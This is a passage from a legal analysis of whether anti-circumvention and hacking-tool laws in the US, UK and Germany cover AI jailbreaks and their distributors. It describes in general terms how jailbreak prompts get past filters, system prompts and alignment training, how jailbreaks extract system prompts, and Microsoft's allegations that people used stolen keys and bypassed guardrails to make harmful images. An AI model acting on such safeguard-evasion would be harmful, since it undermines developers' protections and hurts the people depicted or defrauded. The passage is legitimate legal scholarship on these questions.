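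In *321 Studios v. Metro Goldwyn Mayer Studios, Inc*, Judge Illston (2004) rejected this because the statute bans any technology, product, service, device, component "or part thereof" that is primarily designed to circumvent. Because the ban covers parts, she did not have to decide what the software as a whole was mainly for. Nobody disputed that one part of it existed solely to get past CSS, and that part broke the law. On this reading, a toolmaker is liable for a part designed to circumvent, whatever the rest of the tool does.

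321 also argued that its customers were making lawful backups of films they owned, or copying films no longer under copyright. Illston held that it was irrelevant whether customers used the software legally. "It is the technology itself at issue," she wrote. She also followed the Second Circuit's ruling in Corley's case that buying a DVD does not give the buyer the copyright owner's authority to decrypt it.

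Illston decided all this by summary judgment, which a court can grant only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. 321 lost under the design prong without a trial, and no witness had to be cross-examined about the company's intent. It also lost under the marketing prong because it did not deny marketing the software for circumventing CSS. It argued only that the First Amendment protected the marketing, and Illston replied that the amendment does not protect advertising for something illegal.

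The studios did not win on every point, because Illston could not decide whether the software had only limited commercial purposes other than circumvention. That was a question for a jury, and neither side had produced much evidence on it. This use prong sounds the most objective of the three, but it was the hardest to resolve. A plaintiff relying on it may need sales figures or customer surveys, whereas a program's design can be seen in its code.

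### RealNetworks

RealNetworks had a better case than 321 in one respect, because it held a licence to use CSS. Its product, RealDVD, saved films from DVDs to a computer's hard disk and added another layer of encryption so that only the person who made a copy could play it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum & Order* (2009), RealNetworks sued the DVD Copy Control Association and several studios on 30 September 2008, and the studios sued it the same day.

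RealNetworks argued that CSS no longer controlled access effectively, because hackers had broken it and published the keys. The court rejected this because the question was whether CSS controlled access for an average consumer, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2009). A licensed player normally has to complete several steps with the disc drive, including authentication, before it can show a film. RealDVD skipped those steps when it played a film saved on the hard disk, and the court held that this was circumvention.

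In *Realnetworks, Inc. et al v. DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. et al*, Judge Patel found that RealNetworks had primarily designed RealDVD to circumvent CSS, even though the product had other obvious uses, such as playing films and keeping a collection in one place. She barred the company from distributing RealDVD or any similar product, "component or part thereof" that circumvented CSS. She accepted that people who back up their own DVDs may well be making fair use of them, but held that selling a tool for making such backups was still illegal.

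The studios also accused RealNetworks of destroying a project manager's engineering notebooks and other records that might have shown how it developed the product. Losing those records could have been a serious problem if the studios had needed to prove what the company privately intended. The loss mattered much less because the court could examine how the finished program worked.

Both decisions came from the same federal trial court, whose rulings do not bind other judges. Patel issued a preliminary injunction rather than a final judgment, and RealNetworks settled in March 2010 before an appeals court could rule. Still, the decisions make it hard to argue that a company can escape the civil tool ban by bundling a circumvention feature with innocent ones.

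The approach works because both products had an identifiable part or operation that got past CSS. It would help less with a tool whose every part has both uses. For example, a program for inspecting any other program as it runs might be useful for breaking encryption, but it may contain no component built for that purpose. A court would then have to decide what "primarily" means after all, and evidence about the designer's plans could become important.

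### Defendants who won without an intent defence

Some defendants have won cases under the civil ban, though not because the plaintiff failed to prove a bad purpose. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the plaintiff sold garage door openers whose signal changed with each use, so that a burglar could not record the signal and replay it. Skylink sold a universal remote that could operate Chamberlain's openers as well as other companies'. Chamberlain argued that the remote bypassed an access control on the copyrighted software inside its openers and met all three prongs of the ban.

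The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink on two grounds. First, Chamberlain had to prove that homeowners lacked its authority to get past the access control, and it had not done so. It had sold its openers without telling buyers that they could use only Chamberlain remotes, so homeowners were entitled to operate their doors with Skylink's. Second, the court required some connection between the access and the rights that copyright protects, and Chamberlain had not explained how opening a garage door helped anyone infringe a copyright.

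Skylink obviously meant its remote to work with Chamberlain's garage door openers, so nobody had to investigate its motives. The argument that buyers had authority to access what they had bought succeeded here, though it had failed for DVD owners. One difference is that the studios had restricted decryption to licensed players, while Chamberlain had placed no comparable restriction on its customers.

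The second ground is less secure. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in California, held that the ban on tools that defeat access controls can apply without any connection to infringement. A defendant there could lose even if the access harmed no copyright.

*Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a similar dispute over printer cartridges, also did not lead to an argument about intent. Static Control sold chips that let other companies' cartridges work in Lexmark printers. The Sixth Circuit held that Lexmark's authentication system did not control access to its printer program, because anyone who bought a printer could read the program's code anyway. Since there was no access control to circumvent, the chip's purpose did not matter.

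### Copyright rules that do require intent

Contributory infringement law, which makes one person liable for another's copying, is a better example of a test that depends on a supplier's intent. The Supreme Court has decided three main cases on it, and the DMCA did not change the rules from those cases.

Under *Sony*, the 1984 video-recorder case, selling a product with substantial lawful uses is not enough to show that the seller wanted people to use it unlawfully. A plaintiff whose only evidence is the product and the seller's general knowledge of misuse will therefore usually lose.

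*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned free file-sharing software, which people used mostly to copy music and films without permission. Its distributors argued that *Sony* protected them because people could also use the software to share files lawfully. The Court held that these lawful uses do not protect a distributor who actively encourages infringement. The rule, as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, applies to anyone who "distributes a device with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The plaintiff must show that purpose by "clear expression" or other affirmative steps.

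The plaintiffs in *Grokster* had evidence of such steps. The distributors had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for music piracy. They had not tried to develop filters, and their advertising revenue rose with use of the software. The Court said that the lack of filters and the advertising revenue would not have been enough on their own. So a plaintiff can prove intent without a confession, but this case was much stronger because the companies had left a record of which users they wanted to attract.

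In March 2026 the Court applied the rules to an internet provider in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox over its subscribers' file-sharing. A jury awarded them $1 billion, but a court of appeals ordered a new trial on the amount. The Supreme Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records a 9–0 vote, with Justice Thomas writing the main opinion and Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreeing only with the result.

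The Court's wording is stricter than many lower courts had assumed. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes it as making a provider liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service "tailored to infringement". According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the Court held that "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing some people will use it to infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, thought the majority had apparently rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution to the infringement could be enough.

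Under the second route, a court can still infer intent from what a company sells. If a service has no use except infringement, the plaintiff can prove intent without an email in which the company admits it. Cox sold internet access, which has far too many lawful uses to support that inference, and it had not encouraged anybody to infringe.

321 Studios might have done much better under this test than it did under the DMCA. The movie studios would have had to show that the company urged customers to infringe or tailored its software to infringement, and 321 would have replied that it sold the software for backups. The result is uncertain because the parties disputed whether such backups were fair use, but the purpose of the backups would at least have been relevant. *Cox* did not change section 1201, so a seller in 321's position today could still lose under the tool ban even if no one proved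 that it wanted customers to infringe.

### Is the DMCA's purpose requirement hard to prove?

Under the civil tool ban, the relevant purpose is usually not hard to prove, because courts can infer it from what a product, or one part of it, does. The makers of DVD-copying software lost even though they had a plausible lawful aim, and Chamberlain lost to Skylink for reasons unrelated to Skylink's state of mind. Proof is harder for multi-purpose tools with no separate circumventing part, and under the use prong, which can require evidence about a whole market.

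The claim that intent is hard to prove is more accurate for crimes. ElcomSoft's acquittal shows that willfulness can be hard to prove to a jury even when everyone agrees what the product was for. But it is one verdict, reached when the DMCA was four years old, and the difficulty was in proving that ElcomSoft knew the law.

The civil ban avoids most of the problem because it requires little proof of purpose. A jailbreak law that required proof that a distributor wanted harmful outputs would lose that advantage. Enforcing it would require the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs had in *Grokster* and the prosecutors lacked in Oslo.

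| Case | Tool or service | Element in dispute | Result | Did purpose decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElcomSoft (2002) | Program that removed eBook restrictions | Whether the company knowingly broke the law | Acquitted | No; knowledge of the law did |
| 321 Studios (2004) | DVD-copying software | Whether one circumventing part was enough | Maker lost | Only the design purpose of that part |
| RealNetworks (2009) | Software that saved DVDs to a hard disk | Whether skipping CSS steps was circumvention | Maker lost at the preliminary stage | Only the design purpose, judged from how it worked |
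| Chamberlain (2004) | Universal garage-door remote | Authority and a link to infringement | Maker won | No |
| Sony (1984) | Video recorder | Whether knowledge of some misuse was enough | Maker won | Partly; lawful uses prevented an inference of intent |
| Grokster (2005) | File-sharing software | Whether distributors promoted infringement | Copyright owners won | Yes, the distributors' purpose |
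| Cox (2026) | Internet access | Whether the provider intended infringement | Provider won | Yes, the provider's purpose |

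## Whether the US ban covers AI jailbreaks

A court applying section 1201 to a jailbreak would have to find that the safeguard controls access to a copyrighted work before it considered anyone's purpose. This was easy to establish for DVDs, because the studios owned the films and a player needed a key to show them. When someone gets a chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, it is less clear what the protected work is or what key the person was supposed to have.

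In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that researchers did not need an exemption from section 1201 to jailbreak AI systems, because the section was unlikely to apply to their work. If she was right, the tool ban probably doesn't cover selling jailbreaks to fraudsters either.

### What the copyrighted work would be

The most promising candidate is the software around the model. In her recommendation in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter describes an AI service as a collection of programs. One provides the screen that users type into, while others add text to their prompts, filter inputs and outputs, and enforce limits on use. She thought copyright likely protected at least some of them.

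The ban is hard to apply to AI jailbreaks because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is already using that software, usually with permission. The DVD Copy Control Association, which had sued Bunner over DeCSS, made this point jointly with AACS LA, which is responsible for similar protection on Blu-ray discs. They argued that getting past a safety guardrail "does not provide any more or less access to the underlying copyrighted work".

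A plaintiff could instead argue that the work is the model itself. Perlmutter noted that nobody had settled whether copyright protects AI models. Even if it does, people who use a model through a website may never gain access to it, because other programs pass messages between them and the model.

The jailbreaker wants the model's output. But US copyright law requires a human author, so a developer would struggle to claim copyright in a scam email that its model generated. If the output reproduced a protected work, such as song lyrics from the training data, the copyright would usually belong to a songwriter or publisher. The developer would then have to explain how its safeguard operated with that owner's authority.

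Perlmutter called the evidence about which works researchers were accessing "thin". She left the question open because she could decide the petition on other grounds.

### The petition for an AI research exemption

One man, Jonathan Weiss, filed the petition during the ninth of the proceedings, held every three years, in which the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the Register's advice. Weiss wanted permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He did not appear at the hearing, and other people made most of the case for the exemption.

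Weiss's supporters were a group of academic researchers, two policy groups (the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy), and HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws. They asked for a broader exemption than he did, one that would have covered "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other harmful outputs.

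An exemption for good-faith security research already existed, but the supporters doubted that it covered all of this. For example, a researcher who gets a model to discriminate by race has found a serious fault, but perhaps not a security flaw. They also said that researchers were abandoning projects because they feared being sued and losing their accounts.

The opponents were the two disc-protection bodies, a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II, and a trade association for app developers called ACT. The disc-protection bodies said that manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and DVD players, and worried that an exemption for AI research might let people attack the copy protection in those devices. A lawyer for Joint Creators II complained that the proposal covered "any computer under the sun". The opponents also said that the supporters had not identified any access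 control that blocked their research, and that the real obstacle was the AI companies' terms of service.

The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register of Copyrights must consult, went further and supported an exemption.

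Perlmutter first narrowed the request to generative AI systems that a company runs on its own servers and offers online, such as ChatGPT. Nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered research on models that people download and run themselves. The academics had cited a paper that found that independent testers preferred Meta's downloadable models because nobody could close their accounts.

She thought the research was valuable and probably non-infringing, and noted that the researchers had taken steps to reduce the risk of harm, such as withholding or abbreviating dangerous outputs. But the exemption's supporters had to prove that section 1201 was preventing the research, and she found that they had not. Even with an exemption, companies would still control their own services and could close a researcher's account.

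### Accounts and rate limits

The supporters had described three barriers: accounts, rate limits and what they called algorithmic safeguards. The U.S. Copyright Office treated each separately.

A login system is a standard example of an access control, because the user must supply a password or another credential. Perlmutter accepted that hacking into one could violate section 1201. But the researchers opened new accounts after a ban, or borrowed a colleague's, and then logged in normally. Most district courts have held that using a valid credential is not circumvention, even by someone without authorisation. The login system has worked as intended, although it has let in somebody the company did not want.

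In one of the supporters' own examples, Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned Reid Southen while he was investigating whether its product plagiarised existing pictures. He opened two more accounts and lost those too, but still completed the project. Perlmutter found no evidence that Midjourney had threatened Southen with a claim under section 1201.

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can make in a given period. Perlmutter found that it is not an access control under the statute, because it requires users to refrain from doing something rather than to supply information. A researcher who waits longer between requests is obeying the limit, but some might instead change their internet address so that the service does not recognise them. On what she called a "thin record", she thought this was probably not circumvention either. She relied on a 2016 decision about a website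 that blocked traffic from certain providers but let the same visitors in through other providers.

NTIA agreed with her about both accounts and rate limits.

### Jailbreak prompts

Perlmutter divided algorithmic safeguards into three kinds. External filters are separate programs that check a prompt before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. System prompts are hidden instructions that the service adds to what the user types. Alignment training adjusts the model itself to make it less likely to produce objectionable text.

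Perlmutter gave two independent reasons for thinking that jailbreak prompts fall outside section 1201. The first was that none of these safeguards "effectively controls access" to a work. A measure that does so requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment to gain access, and the safeguards don't require this. The user types a request and gets an answer unless the request or the answer is forbidden, and Perlmutter observed that a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get through.

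In the lock-pick example, a safeguard is more like a shopkeeper than a lock. The shopkeeper serves anyone who walks in but refuses to sell certain things. A customer who talks him into a forbidden sale has not picked a lock, because the shop door was open.

She added in a footnote that the boundary between permitted and forbidden prompts was badly defined. One study had found that OpenAI's filters missed 60 per cent of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. In another, a filter tested on 200 requests blocked 97 to 99 per cent of the harmful ones, but also 2 to 5 per cent of the helpful ones. These figures add little to her argument. Kaplan had already rejected the idea that a weak access control does not count as one, and a safeguard that catches 97 per cent of harmful requests is hardly weak. The better argument is that a DVD player can supply a key to gain access,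 but nothing a user could supply would entitle him to the forbidden answer.

Her second reason was that even if a safeguard is an access control, a jailbreak prompt does not circumvent it. The service appeared to process jailbreak prompts like any other prompts. Such prompts "may avoid the intent of the algorithmic safeguards", she wrote, but the evidence did not indicate that they avoided, bypassed or impaired the safeguards "as technological measures". A company that punishes a user for a jailbreak does so because of how it reads its own terms of service.

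This second reason seems more open to challenge. The statutory definition of circumvention includes "avoid" and "bypass", and people who write jailbreaks would probably use those words to describe what they do. If a filter is meant to block an answer, and someone words a request so that the filter lets it through, it is fair to say that he has bypassed the filter. Perlmutter herself thought that one family of attacks was closer than the others to traditional circumvention, and said only that these attacks "may not" bypass the safeguard any more than a cleverly worded prompt does.

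The academics had also mentioned fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, which can weaken its safeguards even unintentionally. Perlmutter thought a claim based on fine-tuning would face "several challenges", partly because a safeguard that people damage by accident is hard to regard as an effective control.

NTIA disagreed with Perlmutter about one use of jailbreaks. Developers often train a model not to reveal its system prompt, and NTIA thought that using a jailbreak to extract it would be circumvention. Copyright law fits this use much better than the usual jailbreak, because a system prompt can be a substantial piece of writing by the company's employees, and the jailbreak gives the user access to it. Perlmutter replied that jailbreak prompting, as the parties had described it, was still unlikely to be circumvention.

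If a court adopted NTIA's view, the ban would have an odd scope. It could cover a curious person who extracts a company's instructions to its chatbot, but it would not obviously cover someone who extracts instructions for making a weapon.

### How firm the finding is

Perlmutter stated some of her views more confidently than others. She wrote without qualification that the three kinds of guardrail "do not effectively control access to a work", but said only that the conduct "does not seem to qualify" as circumvention. She formally found that section 1201 "does not inhibit the research described by proponents" where researchers use adversarial prompts or fine-tuning. In the conclusion, she wrote that section 1201 was "unlikely" to apply to "the research conduct identified in the record".

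She found that section 1201 probably does not cover the jailbreaking techniques in the papers before her when researchers use them on online services. She did not rule out that some jailbreaks could violate the Act. She complained of a thin record on the works being accessed and the changing of internet addresses, but the evidence on safeguards was also limited. It came mostly from a few published papers, and she noted that the parties had said little about system prompts.

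Some supporters nevertheless treated the denial as good news. HackerOne's headline was *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the Office had "clarified that common AI research techniques alone do not violate" section 1201, and listed jailbreak prompts among those techniques. This fairly describes the direction of the Office's reasoning, though "do not violate" is stronger than Perlmutter's "unlikely".

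She had given a similar argument for refusing the exemption. If she exempted good-faith researchers without better evidence that they needed an exemption, people might infer that all others who use the same techniques break the law, "when they likely do not".

The finding does not bind a court. The Librarian based the final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), on Perlmutter's recommendation. But the rule grants exemptions, and a refused petition adds nothing to it that a defendant could invoke. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that federal judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive. A person sued over a jailbreak would certainly cite the recommendation. The plaintiff would answer that the Register was only assessing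 whether some academics needed an exemption, based on the evidence they submitted.

The reasoning matters for distributors as well as users, because the statute defines circumvention and access control the same way in its ban on tools as in its ban on acts. If a safeguard is not an access control, a jailbreak for it is not a circumvention tool under section 1201(a)(2), and the three prongs do not apply. Perlmutter's analysis of safeguards did not depend on the researchers' good faith, so it would apply equally to somebody who sold the same prompts to fraudsters.

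The companion ban in section 1201(b) is no more promising for a developer, because it covers only tools that defeat copy protection and other measures that protect copyright. A filter that stops a model from reproducing song lyrics might qualify as such a measure, but one that stops it from helping with a weapon would not.

### What an exemption could have done

Even if Weiss had won, researchers would not have gained permission to share jailbreak tools. The U.S. Copyright Office (2021) wrote in an earlier rule that exemptions "apply only to the conduct of circumventing". If a court later held that jailbreaks were circumvention tools, a researcher who had lawfully tested a chatbot could still have been liable for posting her code so that others could repeat the test.

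This seriously limits research that depends on publication, and only Congress can remove the limit. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act on AI research and invited the supporters to come back in the next proceeding with better evidence.

That proceeding, the tenth, began on 9 June 2026, and petitions were due by 24 August. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to renew every existing exemption that somebody petitioned to renew, except the one for repairing medical devices, which met substantial opposition and will get a full review. On 28 October the Office sorted that exemption and the requests for new or expanded ones into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027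 to October 2030.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes good-faith security research but not AI research, which had no exemption to renew. Any new request for an AI research exemption would be among the ten classes, but the Office's summary of the proceeding names only the class on repairing products that contain software, so it doesn't show whether anyone has asked again.

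In 2024 NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased or infringing output is itself a security flaw. She declined. Nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, and it applies only to devices that the researcher acquired lawfully or has permission to test. Someone jailbreaking a company's online service against its wishes would not usually meet that condition.

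She also had "significant reservations" about dropping the condition. Running a large AI model costs money, and researchers who use a company's servers without permission add to the company's costs. If enough people did this, the company might find it harder to offer cheap or free access to others.

### Microsoft's suit over stolen keys

Perlmutter had noted that no AI company appeared to be using section 1201 to deter the researchers' work. Within a few months Microsoft invoked the DMCA, though against people who were not researchers and who had allegedly done much more than write clever prompts.

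The case concerns how a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia that February, accused four named people, living in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and several others whom Microsoft knew only by aliases or countries. It alleged that some had built and run the tools and others had used them. Microsoft had dropped its claims against a person in Illinois because there might be a criminal case, but it kept the right to sue again.

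According to the complaint, the scheme had two stages. First, the defendants stole paying customers' API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself, and used them with custom software to get into the service. Then they got past its safeguards and generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

According to Microsoft, those safeguards include filters that check each prompt and output for hatred, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find by severity. The service also rewrites prompts for the image generator to make them safer, and monitors customers' behaviour for patterns of abuse.

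The complaint's first paragraph describes "tools specifically designed to bypass the safety guardrails" of generative AI services, which is close to the wording of the design prong. But the suit is not mainly a test of whether jailbreaks violate the DMCA. Microsoft also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under trademark and racketeering laws, and it claimed trespass and interference with contracts under Virginia law. Most of these claims do not depend on whether a safeguard is an access control.

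The hacking and trespass claims can rest on the stolen keys, because both concern using Microsoft's computers without permission. Someone who stole a key and asked only for pictures of horses would face the same basic accusation. Microsoft did accuse three users who had gained access but did not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. The safeguards matter more to Microsoft's account of the harm, since the filters would not have blocked the defendants if they had wanted only pictures of horses.

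Either barrier could be the access control under the DMCA. The copyrighted work would most likely be Microsoft's own software, since, according to the complaint, the company protects its copyright in Azure and licenses customers to use it. The authentication system seems the stronger candidate because it is a conventional login that requires a credential.

Even so, the stolen keys may not be enough for a DMCA claim. The keys were valid, and the decisions Perlmutter relied on hold that using a valid credential without authorisation is not circumvention. Microsoft might have a stronger claim if it showed that the defendants' custom software defeated the authentication system in some other way. If Microsoft instead argued that the defendants circumvented its safeguards, they could cite Perlmutter's finding that guardrails do not control access to a work.

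These remain Microsoft's allegations, but the complaint shows that a large AI company was prepared to plead the DMCA against the alleged makers of tools for getting past its safeguards. Because Microsoft could also accuse them of stealing keys, the case is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who only published a prompt.

### Two rulings about SearchGuard

In July 2026 two federal judges considered a similar question about Google's search engine. Google uses a system called SearchGuard to keep automated programs away from its search results. It sets tests, including CAPTCHA puzzles, that people can usually pass but programs usually cannot. A company called SerpApi sells a service that gets past these tests and collects the search results for its customers.

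Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025 under both the ban on acts and the tool ban. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all the claims, but permanently only for search results that contain no copyrighted material, because no redrafting could save those claims. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed* quoted her order of 20 July, which held that for such results SearchGuard "cannot be said to effectively control access".

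Other results include copyrighted items that belong to somebody else, such as a licensed photograph in the box of facts that Google shows for some searches. For these items, the judge gave Google 21 days to file a new complaint, which would have to allege that the owners had authorised the use of SearchGuard to protect them. Google filed one, and SerpApi (2026) asked the court on 24 August to dismiss it too.

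Both points would be problems for a developer suing over a jailbreak. If a filter blocks a scam email that has no copyright, it is not controlling access to a copyrighted work. If it blocks a protected song, the developer would need to say that the songwriter or publisher had authorised the filter. The developer could instead claim its own software as the work, as Microsoft probably would, but it would then have to explain how a jailbreak gives access to software the user was already running.

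The second ruling went largely the other way. Reddit had sued SerpApi and one of its alleged customers, the AI search company Perplexity, in a different federal court for collecting Reddit posts from Google's results. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July that Judge Engelmayer had let the main DMCA claims proceed.

SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access to posts that any human visitor could read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that Engelmayer responded by comparing SearchGuard to a face-recognition system that opens a front door only for residents. He also held that a copyright owner need not have approved the particular measure, as long as the owner had broadly authorised measures to control access. He distinguished Google's case because Reddit had described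 specific terms in its agreement with Google, whereas Google had said little more than that it held licences.

He dismissed the section 1201(b) claim because SearchGuard keeps programs out but does not control what anyone does with a post after reading it. SerpApi did not dispute that its tool was designed or marketed for circumvention, so the parties again had no need to argue about purpose.

Engelmayer's reasoning makes Perlmutter's conclusion about jailbreaks look a little less secure. Perlmutter had noted that safeguards let through an enormous variety of prompts, but Engelmayer thought SearchGuard could still be an access control even though it lets through an enormous number of people. She had also doubted that changing one's internet address was circumvention. Engelmayer found it plausible that SerpApi engaged in circumvention by using intermediary computers and false identifying information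 to make its requests look human, as Reddit alleged. A lawyer could argue that a jailbreak similarly disguises a forbidden request as an acceptable one.

The analogy is imperfect because SearchGuard sets a test before it shows a page, and passing a test is much closer to the statute's "process" than typing an ordinary question is. Also, Engelmayer decided only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

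An earlier ruling suggests that a bare request for compliance gets little protection. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025), Judge Stein held in December 2025 that a company does not violate the anti-circumvention rules by crawling pages that a website's robots.txt file tells automated programs to leave alone. A term of service that forbids jailbreaking similarly tells users what not to do without stopping them. A filter, however, blocks some requests, so it falls somewhere between robots.txt and SearchGuard.

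A developer who persuaded a court that its filter was more like SearchGuard would still have to name a copyrighted work that the filter protects. The comparison with Reddit is weakest here, because Reddit could point to tens of thousands of posts and comments that it had written itself, while a developer trying to stop its model from explaining how to make a weapon would have nothing so obvious.

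## The case for a test of harmful purpose

Section 1201 is a poor fit for jailbreaks because it protects only copyrighted works, but a legislature could write a new law without that limit. The legislature would still have to choose which purpose to test for. Section 1201's design prong would not separate the researcher from the seller, because they differ in what they want other people to do with the jailbreak.

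Under a harmful-purpose test, distributing a jailbreak would be unlawful only if the distributor intended people to use it to obtain harmful outputs. Several countries already have similar laws for hacking tools. These tools raise nearly the same problem, because a program that finds weak points in a company's network is as useful to the company as to a thief.

### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires member states to criminalise making, selling and distributing hacking tools when two conditions are met. The tool must be "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" one of a few computer crimes, such as breaking into a system or damaging data, and the person must act "with intent that it be used" for one of those crimes.

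The first condition resembles the DMCA's design prong, except that the purpose must be a crime. A tester who breaks into a network with its owner's permission commits no crime, so a tool made for such testers falls outside the article. The second condition is about the person handling the tool. A prosecutor has to prove both conditions, whereas a plaintiff under the DMCA has to prove only one of three prongs.

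Article 6 also rules out liability where the purpose is not to commit a crime, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Authorised testing is only an example, but breaking into a system without permission is itself one of the listed crimes, so a researcher who shares a tool for testing systems without their owners' permission could still be liable. Under a jailbreak law that copied this feature, researchers who test chatbots against the developer's wishes would risk liability too.

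The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the Convention describes a long debate over tools with both good and bad uses. The drafters thought covering only tools designed exclusively for crime would make the offence too hard to prove. They also decided against covering every tool and relying on intent alone. Article 6 is therefore only a partial precedent for a harmful-purpose test, which would rely mainly on intent.

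### The UK offence of supplying hacking tools

The United Kingdom went further than the Convention required. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act (*Computer misuse offences*, on the government's legislation site) makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply "any article intending it to be used to commit, or to assist in" a computer offence. An article can be a program or data, whatever its designer meant it for. In the lock-pick example, a shopkeeper who sold an ordinary screwdriver to help a burglar would be guilty, but he could legally sell a burglar's pick to a museum.

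This part of section 3A depends on the distributor's purpose, as a harmful-purpose test would. But a person can also commit the offence by supplying an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer crime. A researcher who posts a tool on a public website may well believe that somebody will misuse it, even if she hopes nobody does.

Security researchers objected that the offence was too broad before prosecutors had used it much. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported that many in the industry feared the law would affect tools they used every day to study malicious software. The government had responded to their lobbying with guidelines on how to apply the law.

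The Crown Prosecution Service, which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, warns its lawyers that some programs have a "dual use". Under its guidance on section 3A, they should consider whether someone developed the tool solely to commit offences, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, whether many people use it lawfully, and how much thought the suspect gave to who would receive it. A suspect who sent the tool to a closed and vetted list of security professionals is in a better position than one who posted it openly.

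These are sensible questions, but several of them are about the tool and its likely users. They are there because belief in likely misuse is enough for guilt. Where the charge is that the supplier intended a crime, the issue is simpler. Mondaq's *Computer misuse and hacking offences*, a legal explainer, puts it as a matter of the underlying intention, which the jury decides. (It also suggests that recklessness is enough, which is looser than the wording of the Act.)

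CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* criticised a later revision of the guidance for falling short of proposals by a group of academics and legal experts, who wanted prosecutors to weigh a suspect's motives, including whether he was trying to prevent crime or reveal security flaws. This is good evidence that researchers felt exposed, though not that section 3A was the main cause. The Act separately bans unauthorised access to computers, whatever the motive, which probably worries people who test systems without permission more.

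A supporter of the harmful-purpose test can accept both complaints. A jailbreak law could keep the first part of section 3A and leave out the second, and it would not need to ban unauthorised testing.

### The German Constitutional Court's decision

Germany took the opposite approach in 2007, when it added section 202c to its criminal code. The section bans making or supplying computer programs "whose purpose is the commission of" certain computer offences. Read literally, this refers to the program's own purpose, which is hard to define when testers and thieves use the same program.

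Some researchers withdrew or stopped their work without waiting to see whether they would be charged. Stefan Esser, who had published a series of flaws in the programming language PHP, took down the code that demonstrated them. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it in Germany.

Three people challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court, among them the head of a security company and a university teacher who used such tools in his courses. In May 2009 the court refused to take up their complaints because it found that the law, properly read, did not threaten them. It held that the law covers a program only if someone developed or modified it intending it to be used for crime, and if that intention was outwardly visible. It is not enough that the program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. The court's examples of outward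 signs were advertising and a sales policy clearly aimed at illegal use.

So the complainants lost their case but got most of what they wanted. The decision also covered testers who use genuine malware. A tester who obtains malware to check a client's system with the client's consent is not preparing a crime and so lacks the required intent.

The German rule is the most useful precedent for a jailbreak law because the judges interpreted a vague phrase about a program's purpose to mean the intent of whoever developed or modified it, and required observable evidence of that intent. Its main drawback is that it ignores the purpose of someone who only distributes the program. A fraudster who resells a researcher's program does not make it a criminal tool unless he modifies it. A harmful-purpose test for jailbreaks would have to consider each distributor's purpose separately.

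### Devices for secret listening

The United States has had a tool offence of its own since 1968. Section 2512 of title 18 makes it a crime to make, possess or sell a device "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. Prosecutors prove the device's primary use by examining it, and they must also show that the seller knew of that use or should have known. They don't have to prove how the seller hoped customers would use it.

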